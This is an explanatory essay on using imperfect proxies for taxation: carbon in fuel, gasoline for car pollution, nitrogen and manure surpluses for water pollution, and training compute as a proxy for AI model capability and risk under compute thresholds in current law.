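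Uncertainty about the damage per tonne affects a tax differently from variation in damage between tonnes. Suppose every tonne does the same damage, either $100 or $300, but nobody knows which. Then the CV in the earlier formula is zero, and if the government learns the answer, it can correct the tax by changing the rate. Now suppose half of all tonnes do $100 of damage and half do $300, and the government knows this but can't tell them apart. Although it knows the average exactly, any single rate will be wrong for at least half of the tonnes.

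An error in the level of the tax still does harm. On the same assumptions, a tax of $190 achieves 81 percent of the possible gain if the true cost is $340, and 66 percent if it is $120. If the true cost is below $95, the tax does more harm than good. In the model that Eos describes, the estimate without the oceans is below $95, and the estimate with them is just above it.

Because tonnes of carbon dioxide are interchangeable, a uniform tax leads emitters to cut emissions as cheaply as possible, even if the rate is wrong and the total cut is too large or too small. Each emitter makes the cuts that cost less than the tax and skips the ones that cost more, so nobody spends $300 to avoid a tonne while somebody else passes up a chance to avoid one for $30.

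### Taxing the fuel instead

The carbon in a fuel determines how much carbon dioxide it produces, so the government doesn't need a meter on every exhaust pipe. A carbon atom has a mass of 12 units and an oxygen atom has a mass of 16, so a carbon dioxide molecule, with one carbon atom and two oxygen atoms, has a mass of 44. Burning 12 kilograms of carbon therefore produces 44 kilograms of carbon dioxide, or 3.67 times the mass of the carbon.

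A barrel of crude oil contains about 0.114 tonnes of carbon, according to the figures that Pielke (2026), in *Trump's Carbon Tax*, uses. Burning all of it produces

0.114 × 44/12 = 0.418 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

At $190 a tonne, the tax should be about $79 a barrel. In general, if a unit of fuel i contains cᵢ tonnes of carbon and a tonne of carbon dioxide does d dollars of damage, the tax on that unit should be

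tᵢ = d × (44/12) × cᵢ.

The earlier rule for taxing inputs is unusually easy to apply here. The right tax on oil doesn't depend on who buys it or what else they do, whereas the right tax on nitrogen for lettuce depended on how much water the farmer would use. A little carbon escapes as soot or carbon monoxide when a fuel burns badly, but the resulting error in the tax is small. The government can collect the tax from refineries, mines and gas companies, which will pass it on to their customers in the price.

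Most fuel users also have nothing like the mill's filter. The owner of a car or a gas boiler can't make a gallon or a cubic meter of the same fuel release less carbon dioxide. A more efficient model emits less because it burns less fuel, so it lowers the owner's tax in the same proportion.

The tax does have to cover every fuel, or people will switch to the untaxed ones. Pielke treats the war with Iran that began in February 2026 as an accidental experiment. The war stopped traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, and by late September oil prices had risen by the equivalent of a tax of $298 per tonne of carbon, or about $81 per tonne of carbon dioxide. European gas prices rose by much more. Coal was unaffected, so people burned more of it. He expects the extra coal to add about 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026 and cancel more than half of the reduction from burning less oil and gas.

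Charging for carbon is also an established practice. The World Bank counted 87 carbon-pricing schemes in its 2026 review, according to *Dünya Bankası*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sabah. The schemes cover more than 29 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and raised over $107 billion in 2025.

### Where the fuel tax goes wrong

A power plant can capture carbon dioxide from its chimney and store it underground. Suppose a plant burns enough fuel to produce a million tonnes and stores 900,000 of them. At $190 a tonne, an emission tax would cost the plant $19 million, but a fuel tax would cost it $190 million however much it captured. The government can correct this by refunding $190 for each tonne stored, which works like the filter subsidy, but it then has to measure the stored gas and check that it stays there.

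Oil used as a raw material needs similar treatment. If a company turns oil into plastic pipe, most of the carbon stays in the pipe. A refund would correct the tax, provided somebody pays the tax if the pipe is later incinerated.

Methane leaks are harder to tax. Natural gas is mostly methane, and burning a tonne of methane produces 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which do about $520 of damage at $190 a tonne. If the same tonne leaks from a well or pipeline, EPA puts the damage at $1,600. A tax on gas sales misses the leak because the leaked gas is never sold. To tax it, the government would have to find and measure leaks, which brings back the difficulty of metering a whole field.

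Governments often combine greenhouse gases by converting each into the amount of carbon dioxide that would do the same harm, called its carbon dioxide equivalent. But the conversion rate isn't fixed. In EPA's middle estimates, a tonne of methane does as much damage as 8 tonnes of carbon dioxide if emitted in 2020 and nearly 14 if emitted in 2050. The usual conversion, which compares the heat each gas traps over a century, puts the figure at about 28. Methane breaks down within a couple of decades while carbon dioxide lasts for centuries, so the rate depends on how much weight is given to future harm. EPA avoids the conversion by estimating a separate cost for each gas, and a tax could likewise set a separate rate for each.

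### One gallon, two harms

Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which causes about $1.70 of climate damage at $190 a tonne. That damage is the same whether a new hybrid or an old pickup burns the gallon, but the local pollution depends heavily on the car. Gasoline is therefore an excellent proxy for climate damage but a poor one for local pollution, so whether it is a good thing to tax depends on which harm the tax is for.

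In *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution*, Fullerton and West (2010) say that a single car's tailpipe emissions are too hard to measure reliably to be taxed directly, so they look at combinations of taxes on gasoline, engine size and vehicle age instead.

*The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2013), an earlier version of the paper mentioned above, uses about 120 million records from California's smog checks to estimate how much a gasoline tax misses. Each check measures a car's exhaust and records its odometer reading. Knittel and Sandler converted the exhaust measurements into grams of nitrogen oxides, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide per mile. They used the odometer readings to calculate how far people drove between checks, and compared this with gasoline prices over the same period.

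Cars in the dirtiest quarter emitted about ten times as much nitrogen oxide per mile as those in the cleanest. When the cost of driving a mile rose by 10 percent, drivers of the dirtiest cars drove about 2.9 percent less, while drivers of the cleanest didn't cut back. Knittel and Sandler put a dollar value on the pollution, using damage estimates that vary by county for nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons. In 1998, the average harm was 61 cents a gallon. The best uniform tax was 86 cents, because Diamond's weights are larger for cars whose drivers respond more, and those were the dirty ones.

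They simulated several taxes and calculated how much of the economic loss from this pollution would remain under each. Averaged over 1998 to 2008, their results imply these reductions:

| Gasoline tax | Share of the loss removed |
|---|---|
| One rate, equal to average harm | 27% |
| Best single rate | 30% |
| Best rate for each county | 35% |
| Best rate for each vehicle age | 66% |
| Best rate for each age and county | 73% |

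Setting the single rate correctly adds only three percentage points. Taking the car's age into account more than doubles the gain, because age is a good predictor of how much a car pollutes. But emissions vary even among cars of the same age and model. Among 2001 Toyota Corollas with the same engine, tested in 2009, the standard deviation of carbon monoxide emissions was 36 percent of the mean.

The single rate does badly mainly because a few cars are extremely dirty. They raise the average, so a tax equal to average harm overcharges 72 percent of vehicles. Scrapping the dirtiest 1 percent would raise the share removed by the best single rate from 30 to 38 percent. Knittel and Sandler also derive a formula for the share removed when harm follows a lognormal distribution, which has many small values and a few very large ones. The formula is e^(−σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the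 logarithm of harm. This equals 1/(1 + CV²) for that distribution, and with their data it gives 23 percent, a little below the simulated figure.

Adding climate damage changes the result because every gallon does the same amount of it. Counting it raises the average harm per gallon without making cars differ more from one another, so CV falls and dirty cars account for a smaller share of the harm the tax is meant to correct. When Knittel and Sandler added an extra harm that was identical for every gallon, the best uniform tax removed most of the combined loss once that harm exceeded 20 cents a gallon. At $1 a gallon, the tax removed slightly more than 80 percent.

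## What fertilizer taxes show about a loose proxy

Nitrogen fertilizer is a much looser proxy for water pollution than fuel is for carbon emissions. Nearly all the carbon in gasoline ends up in the air, whoever burns it, but only some of the nitrogen a farmer spreads reaches water, and how much depends on the field, the weather and the farmer. Economists have simulated nitrogen taxes in detail, and several governments have imposed them.

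### How nitrogen gets into water

Crops take up much of their nitrogen as nitrate, and soil bacteria turn most other forms of nitrogen, including those in manure, into nitrate. Nitrate dissolves easily, and soil barely holds it. If rain or irrigation brings more water than the soil can store, the excess drains past the roots and carries away any nitrate the crop hasn't used. The rest of the nitrogen leaves in the harvest, escapes into the air as gas, or stays in the soil for later crops.

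Where the fertilizer ends up therefore depends heavily on timing and soil. Most of a kilogram spread on a growing crop in dry weather may end up in the harvest, but if it is spread on bare sand before a wet winter, most of it may reach the groundwater. *Environmental effects of manure policy options in The Netherlands* (2004) relates nitrate in shallow groundwater to land use, soil type, the groundwater level and the nitrogen surplus, which is the nitrogen that reaches the land minus the nitrogen that leaves in its products. On dry sandy soils, the surplus has to stay below 60 to 140 kilograms per hectare a year.

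The lettuce formula that Larson and colleagues fitted for the Salinas Valley puts numbers on the effect of irrigation. With their estimates filled in, it is

nitrate = −26.06 − 0.152N + 0.158W + 0.000363NW,

with nitrate and nitrogen (N) in kilograms per hectare and water (W) in millimeters. One more kilogram of nitrogen therefore adds −0.152 + 0.000363W kilograms of nitrate. With 750 millimeters of water, the usual amount for a crop in the valley, that is 0.12 kilograms. With 1,000 millimeters it is 0.21, and with 1,500 it is 0.39. Two growers on identical soil can buy the same extra bag of fertilizer, and one will add more than three times as much nitrate to the groundwater as the other.

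### Taxing water instead of nitrogen

The pollutant is a form of nitrogen, so nitrogen seems the natural thing to tax. To test this, Larson and colleagues looked for the tax that would cut leaching by 20 percent, from about 114 kilograms per hectare to 91, at the lowest cost. The simulated crops received between 30 and 230 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and between 200 and 1,600 millimeters of water.

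They measured cost as deadweight loss, which is what growers and their suppliers lose, minus the revenue that the government collects. This leaves out the benefit of cleaner water, which is the same for every tax that meets the target. The answer could depend on how easily growers can replace one input with the other, so they tried three formulas for how yield depends on water and nitrogen. The quadratic and square-root formulas allow a fair amount of replacement, and the third, called Mitscherlich-Baule, allows very little. The deadweight losses per hectare were:

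| Yield formula | Tax on both | Tax on water only | Tax on nitrogen only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | $8.74 | $8.90 | $25.85 |
| Square-root | $9.20 | $9.49 | $25.59 |
| Mitscherlich-Baule | $1.58 | $1.61 | $445.94 |

Taxing water alone costs only 2 or 3 percent more than taxing both inputs at the best rates. Taxing nitrogen alone costs nearly three times as much as taxing water under the first two formulas, and more than 270 times as much under the third.

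Leaching responds much more to water than to nitrogen. According to the leaching formula, a grower starting from the usual practice leaches about 1.5 percent less nitrate by using 1 percent less water, but only 0.2 percent less by using 1 percent less nitrogen. A nitrogen tax therefore has to be very high. Under the square-root formula, it is $0.76 a kilogram on fertilizer that costs $0.70, and growers cut their nitrogen use by 42 percent. Even then, most of the reduction in nitrate comes from water, because a crop short of nitrogen uses less water and growers irrigate it less.

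Farmers would also accept the nitrogen tax more readily. They would pay about $79 per hectare in nitrogen tax, compared with $138 in water tax, because they would use so much less fertilizer. A government that chose the tax with the lower payments would therefore choose the more wasteful one.

The simulation treats all farms as identical and fixes the schedule, with six equal waterings and three doses of fertilizer per crop. Growers in the model can't reduce leaching by timing their fertilizer better, so the results don't measure how much a tax on either input would lose by failing to reward good timing.

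### When farmers switch to something else

The lettuce growers used less of both inputs whichever the government taxed. Other farmers may switch to another polluting input, as the cloth mill switched to peat. The USDA Economic Research Service gives the example of a tax on herbicides. Farmers who spray less may cultivate the soil more to kill weeds, and the loosened soil can wash into streams.

A tax can fail completely when people can switch to an untaxed substitute. *Determining the economic gains from regulation at the extensive and intensive margins* (Goetz, Schmid and Lehmann, 2006) simulates a typical 20-hectare Swiss farm near Lake Baldegg over 30 years. The farmer chooses among 13 combinations of crop and growing method, and the model includes the nitrogen each crop leaves in the soil for the next. Under a tax on the nitrogen in manufactured fertilizer, with no limit on manure, the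 farmer replaced nearly all the fertilizer he gave up with manure, and nitrate pollution did not fall.

For their main comparison, they therefore capped manure at the amount farmers used before the tax. With that cap in place, a tax of 145 percent of the price of fertilizer nitrogen reduced nitrate in the groundwater by an average of 8.5 milligrams a liter, from a starting level of 46. This cost the farm 28.8 Swiss francs per hectare a year, not counting the tax payments.

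The tax changed how much fertilizer the farmer used but not what he grew. At every rate from zero to 200 percent, he planted six hectares of maize, ten of winter wheat and four of pasture, using the same methods. That is a weakness because the same dose of nitrogen results in more nitrate leaching under some crops than under others.

Goetz and colleagues derive the correction. If a hectare of some crop receives x kilograms of nitrogen and leaches g(x) kilograms of nitrate, and each kilogram of nitrate does d dollars of damage, the right tax on nitrogen is d·g′(x) a kilogram. The farmer then pays d·g′(x)·x for the hectare, whereas an emission tax would charge d·g(x). So each hectare of that crop needs an additional tax of

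s = d·[g(x) − g′(x)·x].

If leaching is proportional to nitrogen, s is zero and the nitrogen tax is enough. If leaching speeds up as the dose increases, s can be negative, which makes it a subsidy. For example, a hectare might receive 100 kilograms of nitrogen and leach 30 kilograms of nitrate, while one more kilogram of nitrogen would leach another half a kilogram. The nitrogen tax would then charge the farmer for 50 kilograms of nitrate, 20 more than the hectare leaches, so he should get back the charge on those 20.

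In the Swiss simulation, a nitrogen tax combined with taxes and subsidies on particular crops led the farmer to grow 2.5 of his six hectares of maize with a cover crop, which keeps the ground planted over the winter. The combination cost 24.5 francs per hectare and reduced nitrate by 8.5 milligrams a liter. The nitrogen tax alone cost about 18 percent more for the same reduction.

Taxing only the land made nitrate pollution worse. The farmer used 113 kilograms of fertilizer on each hectare instead of 103, and nitrate in the groundwater rose from 46 to nearly 48 milligrams a liter.

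### What precision costs

In Claassen and Horan's simulation, a single tax rate for a whole region was no fairer than a different rate for each sub-region. Farm taxes large enough to change market prices also change what land earns, and landowners' gains varied more between sub-regions under the uniform tax than under the tailored taxes.

But tailoring a tax costs money. To charge farmers for estimated runoff, an agency needs a computer model of each site and must monitor every input and farming method the model uses, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. To collect a fertilizer tax, it needs only the sales records of manufacturers and importers. In Austria, Finland and Sweden, collecting one cost about 0.75 percent of the revenue.

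These costs can make an input tax the better choice, as they did in the model of England's River Kennet catchment mentioned earlier. *Emission versus Input Taxes for Diffuse Nitrate Pollution Control in the Presence of Transaction Costs* (2002) accepts that computer models may be good enough to set an emission tax without metering fields, but cites evidence that emission-based policies cost more per hectare to run.

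The other simulations leave out running costs, but their results show how much extra running cost would cancel a tax's advantage. The Swiss crop taxes save 4.3 francs per hectare a year. If checking what grows in each field costs more than that, the nitrogen tax alone is the better policy. Under two of the three lettuce formulas, the water tax saves about $16 or $17 per hectare compared with the nitrogen tax. If metering each grower's water costs $20 more per hectare than taxing fertilizer, the government should tax the fertilizer. Under the third formula, the saving is $444, so the meters would almost certainly be worth it.

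### Sweden's tax on fertilizer

Many governments taxed fertilizer to raise money rather than to discourage its use. Larson and colleagues say that taxes in Wisconsin, Iowa and Europe mainly paid for pollution programs. *Fertiliser taxes – implementation issues*, Scott's report for Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, lists taxes of 10 to 72 percent of the price of fertilizer in Austria, Finland and Sweden. For each 1 percent increase in price, farmers in those countries bought 0.1 to 0.5 percent less.

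Sweden introduced its fertilizer tax in 1984 and dropped it in 2010. The government argued for repeal in a memorandum, *Slopad skatt på gödselmedel* ("Abolished tax on fertilizers"). The tax on nitrogen could reach about 20 percent of the fertilizer's price, and an official inquiry had concluded that it had little effect on how much farmers used. That fits Scott's figures, under which a 20 percent price increase would reduce use by roughly 2 to 10 percent.

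A small percentage cut in fertilizer can produce a larger percentage cut in pollution, because the pollution comes from the surplus that the crop doesn't absorb. If a farmer spreads 100 kilograms and the crop absorbs 50, cutting 10 kilograms that the crop didn't need reduces the surplus from 50 to 40, or by 20 percent. Scott describes a Dutch study that assumed this same ratio. Modeling in a larger European study was less encouraging, with a 50 percent tax reducing fertilizer use by 9 to 23 percent and surpluses by only 10 to 15 percent.

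It is hard to tell how much the Swedish tax achieved. Sales of nitrogen fertilizer fell between 1990 and 2009 and rose again over the decade after the repeal, but a financial crisis and large swings in fertilizer prices came in the same period. *The relative cost-efficiency of arable nitrogen management in Sweden* (Brady, 2003) explains that Sweden also paid farmers to reduce pollution and regulated how they used their land.

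Sweden's tax also covered cadmium, a toxic metal that contaminates phosphate fertilizer, and the government found that this part of the tax had a clearer effect. The cadmium reaching farmland in phosphate fertilizer had fallen drastically since the early 1990s. Cadmium does nothing for crops, so suppliers could avoid the tax by selling cleaner phosphate, and farmers could use as much fertilizer as before. Suppliers couldn't remove the nitrogen from nitrogen fertilizer, because it is what farmers buy the fertilizer for.

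The government's main reason for repeal was competition. Sweden was the only country in the European Union with a general tax on both nitrogen and cadmium in fertilizer, and Swedish farmers had to compete with farmers who didn't pay it. When a new government considered bringing the tax back, two Moderate Party members of parliament repeated this argument in *Handelsgödselskatten är skadlig* ("The fertilizer tax is harmful") (Malmberg and Bengtsson, 2014). By then, according to AgriFood (2015), supporters and opponents were making contradictory claims about what the tax would do. Opponents said it wouldn't reduce fertilizer use or pollution in the Baltic Sea, and would hurt farmers' competitiveness. Both claims can be true, but they are in tension, because a tax too small to change what farmers do mostly just moves money, which a refund could return to them.

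Florida tied a crude tax to measured pollution. Since 1994, farmers in the Everglades Agricultural Area have paid a tax on each acre of cropland, whatever they do on it. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, the tax started at $24.89 an acre and was due to rise every four years, to as much as $35 by 2006, unless phosphorus fell by 25 percent across the whole basin. Officials measured phosphorus in the water in drainage ditches. No farmer could lower the tax alone, but there were few enough farms that neighbors could put pressure on heavy polluters. The agency thought that taxing each farm's phosphorus directly would be more efficient and might be practical with so few polluters.

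### The Dutch tax on surpluses

The Netherlands taxed something closer to the harm. Under a scheme called MINAS (short for mineral accounting system), which began charging in 1998, farmers recorded the nitrogen and phosphate that came onto the farm in feed, fertilizer, animals and manure, and the amounts that left in milk, meat, crops and manure. The difference was the farm's surplus. Scott describes how farmers paid nothing on a set allowance per hectare and a levy on each kilogram above it:

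levy per hectare = rate × (inputs − outputs − allowance), if that is positive.

Suppose a farm brings in 400 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and sells 120, leaving a surplus of 280. If the allowance is 250, the farmer pays tax on 30 kilograms per hectare. Over the following years, the government reduced the allowances and raised the rates steeply, especially for phosphate.

A surplus tax rewards farmers for some changes that a fertilizer tax does not. A dairy farmer could lower his surplus tax by choosing feed with less nitrogen, without producing less milk. He could also lower it by spreading manure when the grass could use it, because he could then buy less fertilizer.

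Scott reports a study by Ondersteijn of specialist dairy farms from 1997 to 1999. How farmers managed feeding, grazing and fertilizer explained their nitrogen surpluses far better than the structure of the farm did, including how intensively it produced milk. A tax on milk or cows would therefore have missed most of the variation in surpluses between farms. Each extra kilogram of fertilizer nitrogen per hectare added between 0.76 and 0.84 kilograms to the surplus. The farmers in the study had help from consultants and research institutes, so they may not have been typical.

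In the first year, 38 percent of the specialist dairy farms whose accounts had been checked owed tax, and in the second year 49 percent did. Among those that owed tax, farms with fewer than 2.5 livestock units per hectare paid an average of €2,340 in the first year and €2,020 in the second, while more densely stocked farms paid an average of €1,820 and €1,840. An official who estimated pollution from livestock density would have expected the more densely stocked farms to pay more.

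The accounts left out nitrogen that falls from the air and nitrogen that clover draws from it. They also left out phosphate in manufactured fertilizer, although the original plan had included it, so a farmer could replace taxed phosphate from manure with untaxed phosphate from manufactured fertilizer. A surplus is also still a proxy for harm, because the same surplus puts more nitrate into groundwater under dry sand than under wetter soils. A levy therefore had to vary with the soil to match the harm.

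RIVM, the Dutch public health and environment institute, found that high nitrate concentrations in groundwater fell substantially under the country's manure policy, though not enough to end breaches of the European standard. MINAS was only one part of that policy, so not all of the decline can be attributed to it.

A court ruling ended the scheme. The European Union's Nitrates Directive requires governments to limit how much manure farmers spread, normally to 170 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year, according to an opinion at the European Court of Justice. The Dutch government chose MINAS instead of such a limit (Wright and Mallia, 2021). The European Commission doubted that MINAS was an adequate substitute, according to the Dutch government's *Derogation memorandum*, and took the Netherlands to court. One objection was that MINAS set no fixed limit on the fertilizer or manure that farmers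 could spread in a year (edie, *Court says Holland and France in breach of directives*). The Dutch government also acknowledged that it allowed 300 kilograms per hectare on grazing land, above the directive's limit.

The Netherlands lost *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2003) at the European Court of Justice. The law required a maximum, and a tax alone could not satisfy it because a tax lets people exceed any quantity as long as they pay.

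MINAS had other troubles. *The Failure Of The Dutch MINAS Policy* (Wright, 2006) concludes that the scheme was well designed according to economic theory but had problems from the outset, and looks for the explanation in the costs of running it. In 2006 the government replaced MINAS with limits on inputs, specifically the nitrogen and phosphate farmers could apply. RIVM expected the new limits to be stricter than MINAS. PBL's *Evaluation of the Manure and Fertilisers Act 2016* (2017) reports that environmental quality improved further after the change. The cruder base did not stop progress, but the limits were also tighter, so the improvement doesn't show which base works better at the same strictness.

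## How closely training compute tracks capability

Training compute is a good guide to how capable a model will be when developers use the same methods, but a much poorer one when their methods differ, even for models released in the same year. A regulator can still use compute to decide which models to inspect, but a tax per FLOP can be set correctly only if each extra FLOP adds a known amount of harm. Nearly all the research in favor of using compute is about deciding which models to inspect.

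### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defense of training compute as a measure in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that it is the best available way to identify general-purpose models that might do large-scale harm, and much of their argument is practical.

A developer can easily calculate the total compute used in training, and can estimate it beforehand because developers plan runs that cost millions of dollars. A government can therefore require precautions, such as protection against theft, during training, before there is a finished model to test. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the developer's code or data. Compute is also hard to fake. A developer could lower a model's score on one test without weakening its other abilities, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

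Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10²⁵. Rules that apply only to very large runs therefore do not affect universities and small companies.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that large-scale computing is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip has limited capacity, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Few companies make the equipment. When the paper came out, ASML of the Netherlands was the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan made most of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market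 for data center graphics processors. Seeing a data center doesn't reveal what it is running, so its owner would have to report that, but compute is still far easier to measure than nitrate under a field.

### Counting a training run

For each token it reads during training, a language model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each of them. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

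training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An inspector could also estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The example run would therefore need about 190,000 chip-weeks, or 19,000 chips for ten weeks. In practice, chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so the run would take longer, and multiplying chip-hours by rated speed would overstate the compute.

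It is less clear which operations to include. Most of the compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long initial run on general data. Developers then improve the model in shorter stages called post-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning, a common kind of post-training, usually added only about 1 percent more compute. The EU's AI Act counts both, along with the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic data, which is training material made by another model.

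Heim and Koessler consider that choice important, but they think the exact method of measuring pre-training compute matters much less, because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold every year. That is reasonable for a legal threshold, since most runs will fall well above or well below it. It is less reasonable for a tax, because a counting rule that doubles the measured compute also doubles the bill.

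### What scaling laws predict

The main evidence that compute produces capability comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs. They predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In a simple version,

L = a × C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and α are constants. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by 11 percent, whether the run grows from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP or from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. The formula assumes that the developer adds parameters and data in sensible proportions and keeps to the same methods. Sastry and colleagues note that better designs have steeper curves.

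Capability usually improves as loss falls, but not always smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of arithmetic in the GPT-3 models. Smaller versions got almost every sum wrong, and then scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, which gives a nearly correct answer no more credit than a wild guess. The jumps still matter, because the danger often depends on whether a model can finish a harmful task.

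Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* compares many models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On hard mathematics problems, the gain was about 17 points, with much more scatter.

Comparisons like these mix models that use different methods. Meta came closer to a controlled experiment in 2024, when it released eight Llama 3 language models over eight months, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The methods probably changed little between releases. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, fitted a trend to the eight models and used it to predict how much better OpenAI's GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, which used a tenth as much pre-training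 compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted.

More compute increases capability, but each additional FLOP adds less as the total grows. If a tenfold increase adds 12 points, one more FLOP adds about 5.2/C points, where C is the total compute already used. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP takes 9 × 10²⁴ extra FLOP, and the next 12 points take 9 × 10²⁵. A flat tax per FLOP would therefore cost the developer ten times as much for the later 12 points as for the earlier ones.

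### The lines in current law

Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Heim and Koessler, the developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can also try to show that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as their number of users. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) lists the presumption as in force.

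President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act use the same figure. California's act took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027 (Tam, *United States*). Illinois also has a frontier AI law, which requires yearly independent audits from 2028. As of late November 2026, no federal statute overrode these laws, and a sponsor of the leading bill in Congress wanted it to preserve stronger state rules (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

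A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10²⁶.

Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some support them if governments use them well, some would avoid them because compute is a poor proxy for risk, and others would accept them only alongside closer proxies for risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using compute alone, partly because it doesn't capture how companies distribute a model or how widely people adopt it.

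### Why a good filter can be a bad price

Suppose developers release 1,000 models, 20 of them cross a compute threshold, and one of those 20 is dangerous. The threshold lets a regulator find the dangerous model with 20 tests instead of 1,000.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds as part of a two-stage system, in which compute determines which models to test and the tests determine which models to restrict. Without the threshold, companies would have to run thousands of expensive tests on models that almost certainly can't do anything dangerous. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer pays for some tests and then carries on.

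Suppose the government instead taxes the 20 models at a flat rate per FLOP, with no tests. Nineteen of them do no harm, so CV is about 4.4. On the straight-line assumptions used earlier, even the best rate achieves only 5 percent of the possible gain, so the threshold that was excellent for choosing which models to test is a poor basis for a tax.

A tax would run into trouble even if harm always rose with compute. Here are two invented patterns of expected harm:

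| Training compute | Danger comes late | Danger comes early |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $0 | $0 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $1 million | $900 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Both patterns rank the models in the same order, so a regulator who wants to tackle the riskiest model first would start with the same one either way. But the right tax rate is very different. Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, each extra 10¹⁸ FLOP adds 11 cents of harm if danger comes late and $100 if it comes early. Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, it adds about $11 if danger comes late and $1 if it comes early. A flat rate would be right only if ten times the compute always meant ten times the harm. By Denain's figures, ten times the compute adds 12 points on the science questions, so harm would have to grow tenfold with every 12 points, and nobody has shown that it does.

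Heim and Koessler's own argument counts against using compute to set a price. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because it is imperfectly correlated with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Suppose each of those correlations is 0.8 and the errors are unrelated. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8³, or 0.51, which gives an R² of 0.26. Compute would then predict harm about as well as a car's fuel-economy rating predicts its lifetime emissions.

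One proposal is that governments should attach only cheap, provisional requirements to crude proxies and save costly or final ones for more accurate proxies. Notifying a regulator would cost developers little, but a tax large enough to change which models they train would be costly. It would also be final unless the government refunded developers whose models turned out to be harmless.

### Smaller models that do better

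The computer scientist Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she points out that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM 176B despite having less than 5 percent as many parameters. Hooker attributes such results to cleaner data, better training methods and better designs.

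These examples are weaker evidence than they look about how compute tracks capability at a single date. Training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as training a 180-billion-parameter model on 670 billion tokens. The small models that did better are also newer than the large models they outperformed, so part of the gap comes from progress in methods.

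Hooker's stronger point is that developers can improve a model after pre-training by fine-tuning it, giving it tools such as a search engine, or having it produce many answers and picking the best. She cites estimates that some of these techniques help as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times, while adding little or nothing to the official count. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

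Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They accepted that post-training helps and suggested lowering the threshold to allow for it. But they doubted that post-training would let a model overtake others with vastly more pre-training, and noted that some of the techniques work better on larger models. This is a fair defense of thresholds, but it doesn't help a tax much, because a lower threshold still wouldn't separate a model with good post-training from one without it.

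Capability also varies from one skill to another. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines nearly 40 tests into one index. Its *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.90 between a test and the index, but the lowest is 0.46. A measure that predicts general ability may predict a particular dangerous skill much less well.

### Biological models

Some of the most worrying capabilities need little compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how researchers took MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules, and had it look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. The article adds that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little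 compute to train compared with a leading language model.

Heim and Koessler say that specialized biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models. Data quality matters much more for these tools, and their scaling laws are not well established. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for such tools at all, since so many groups could afford to cross it.

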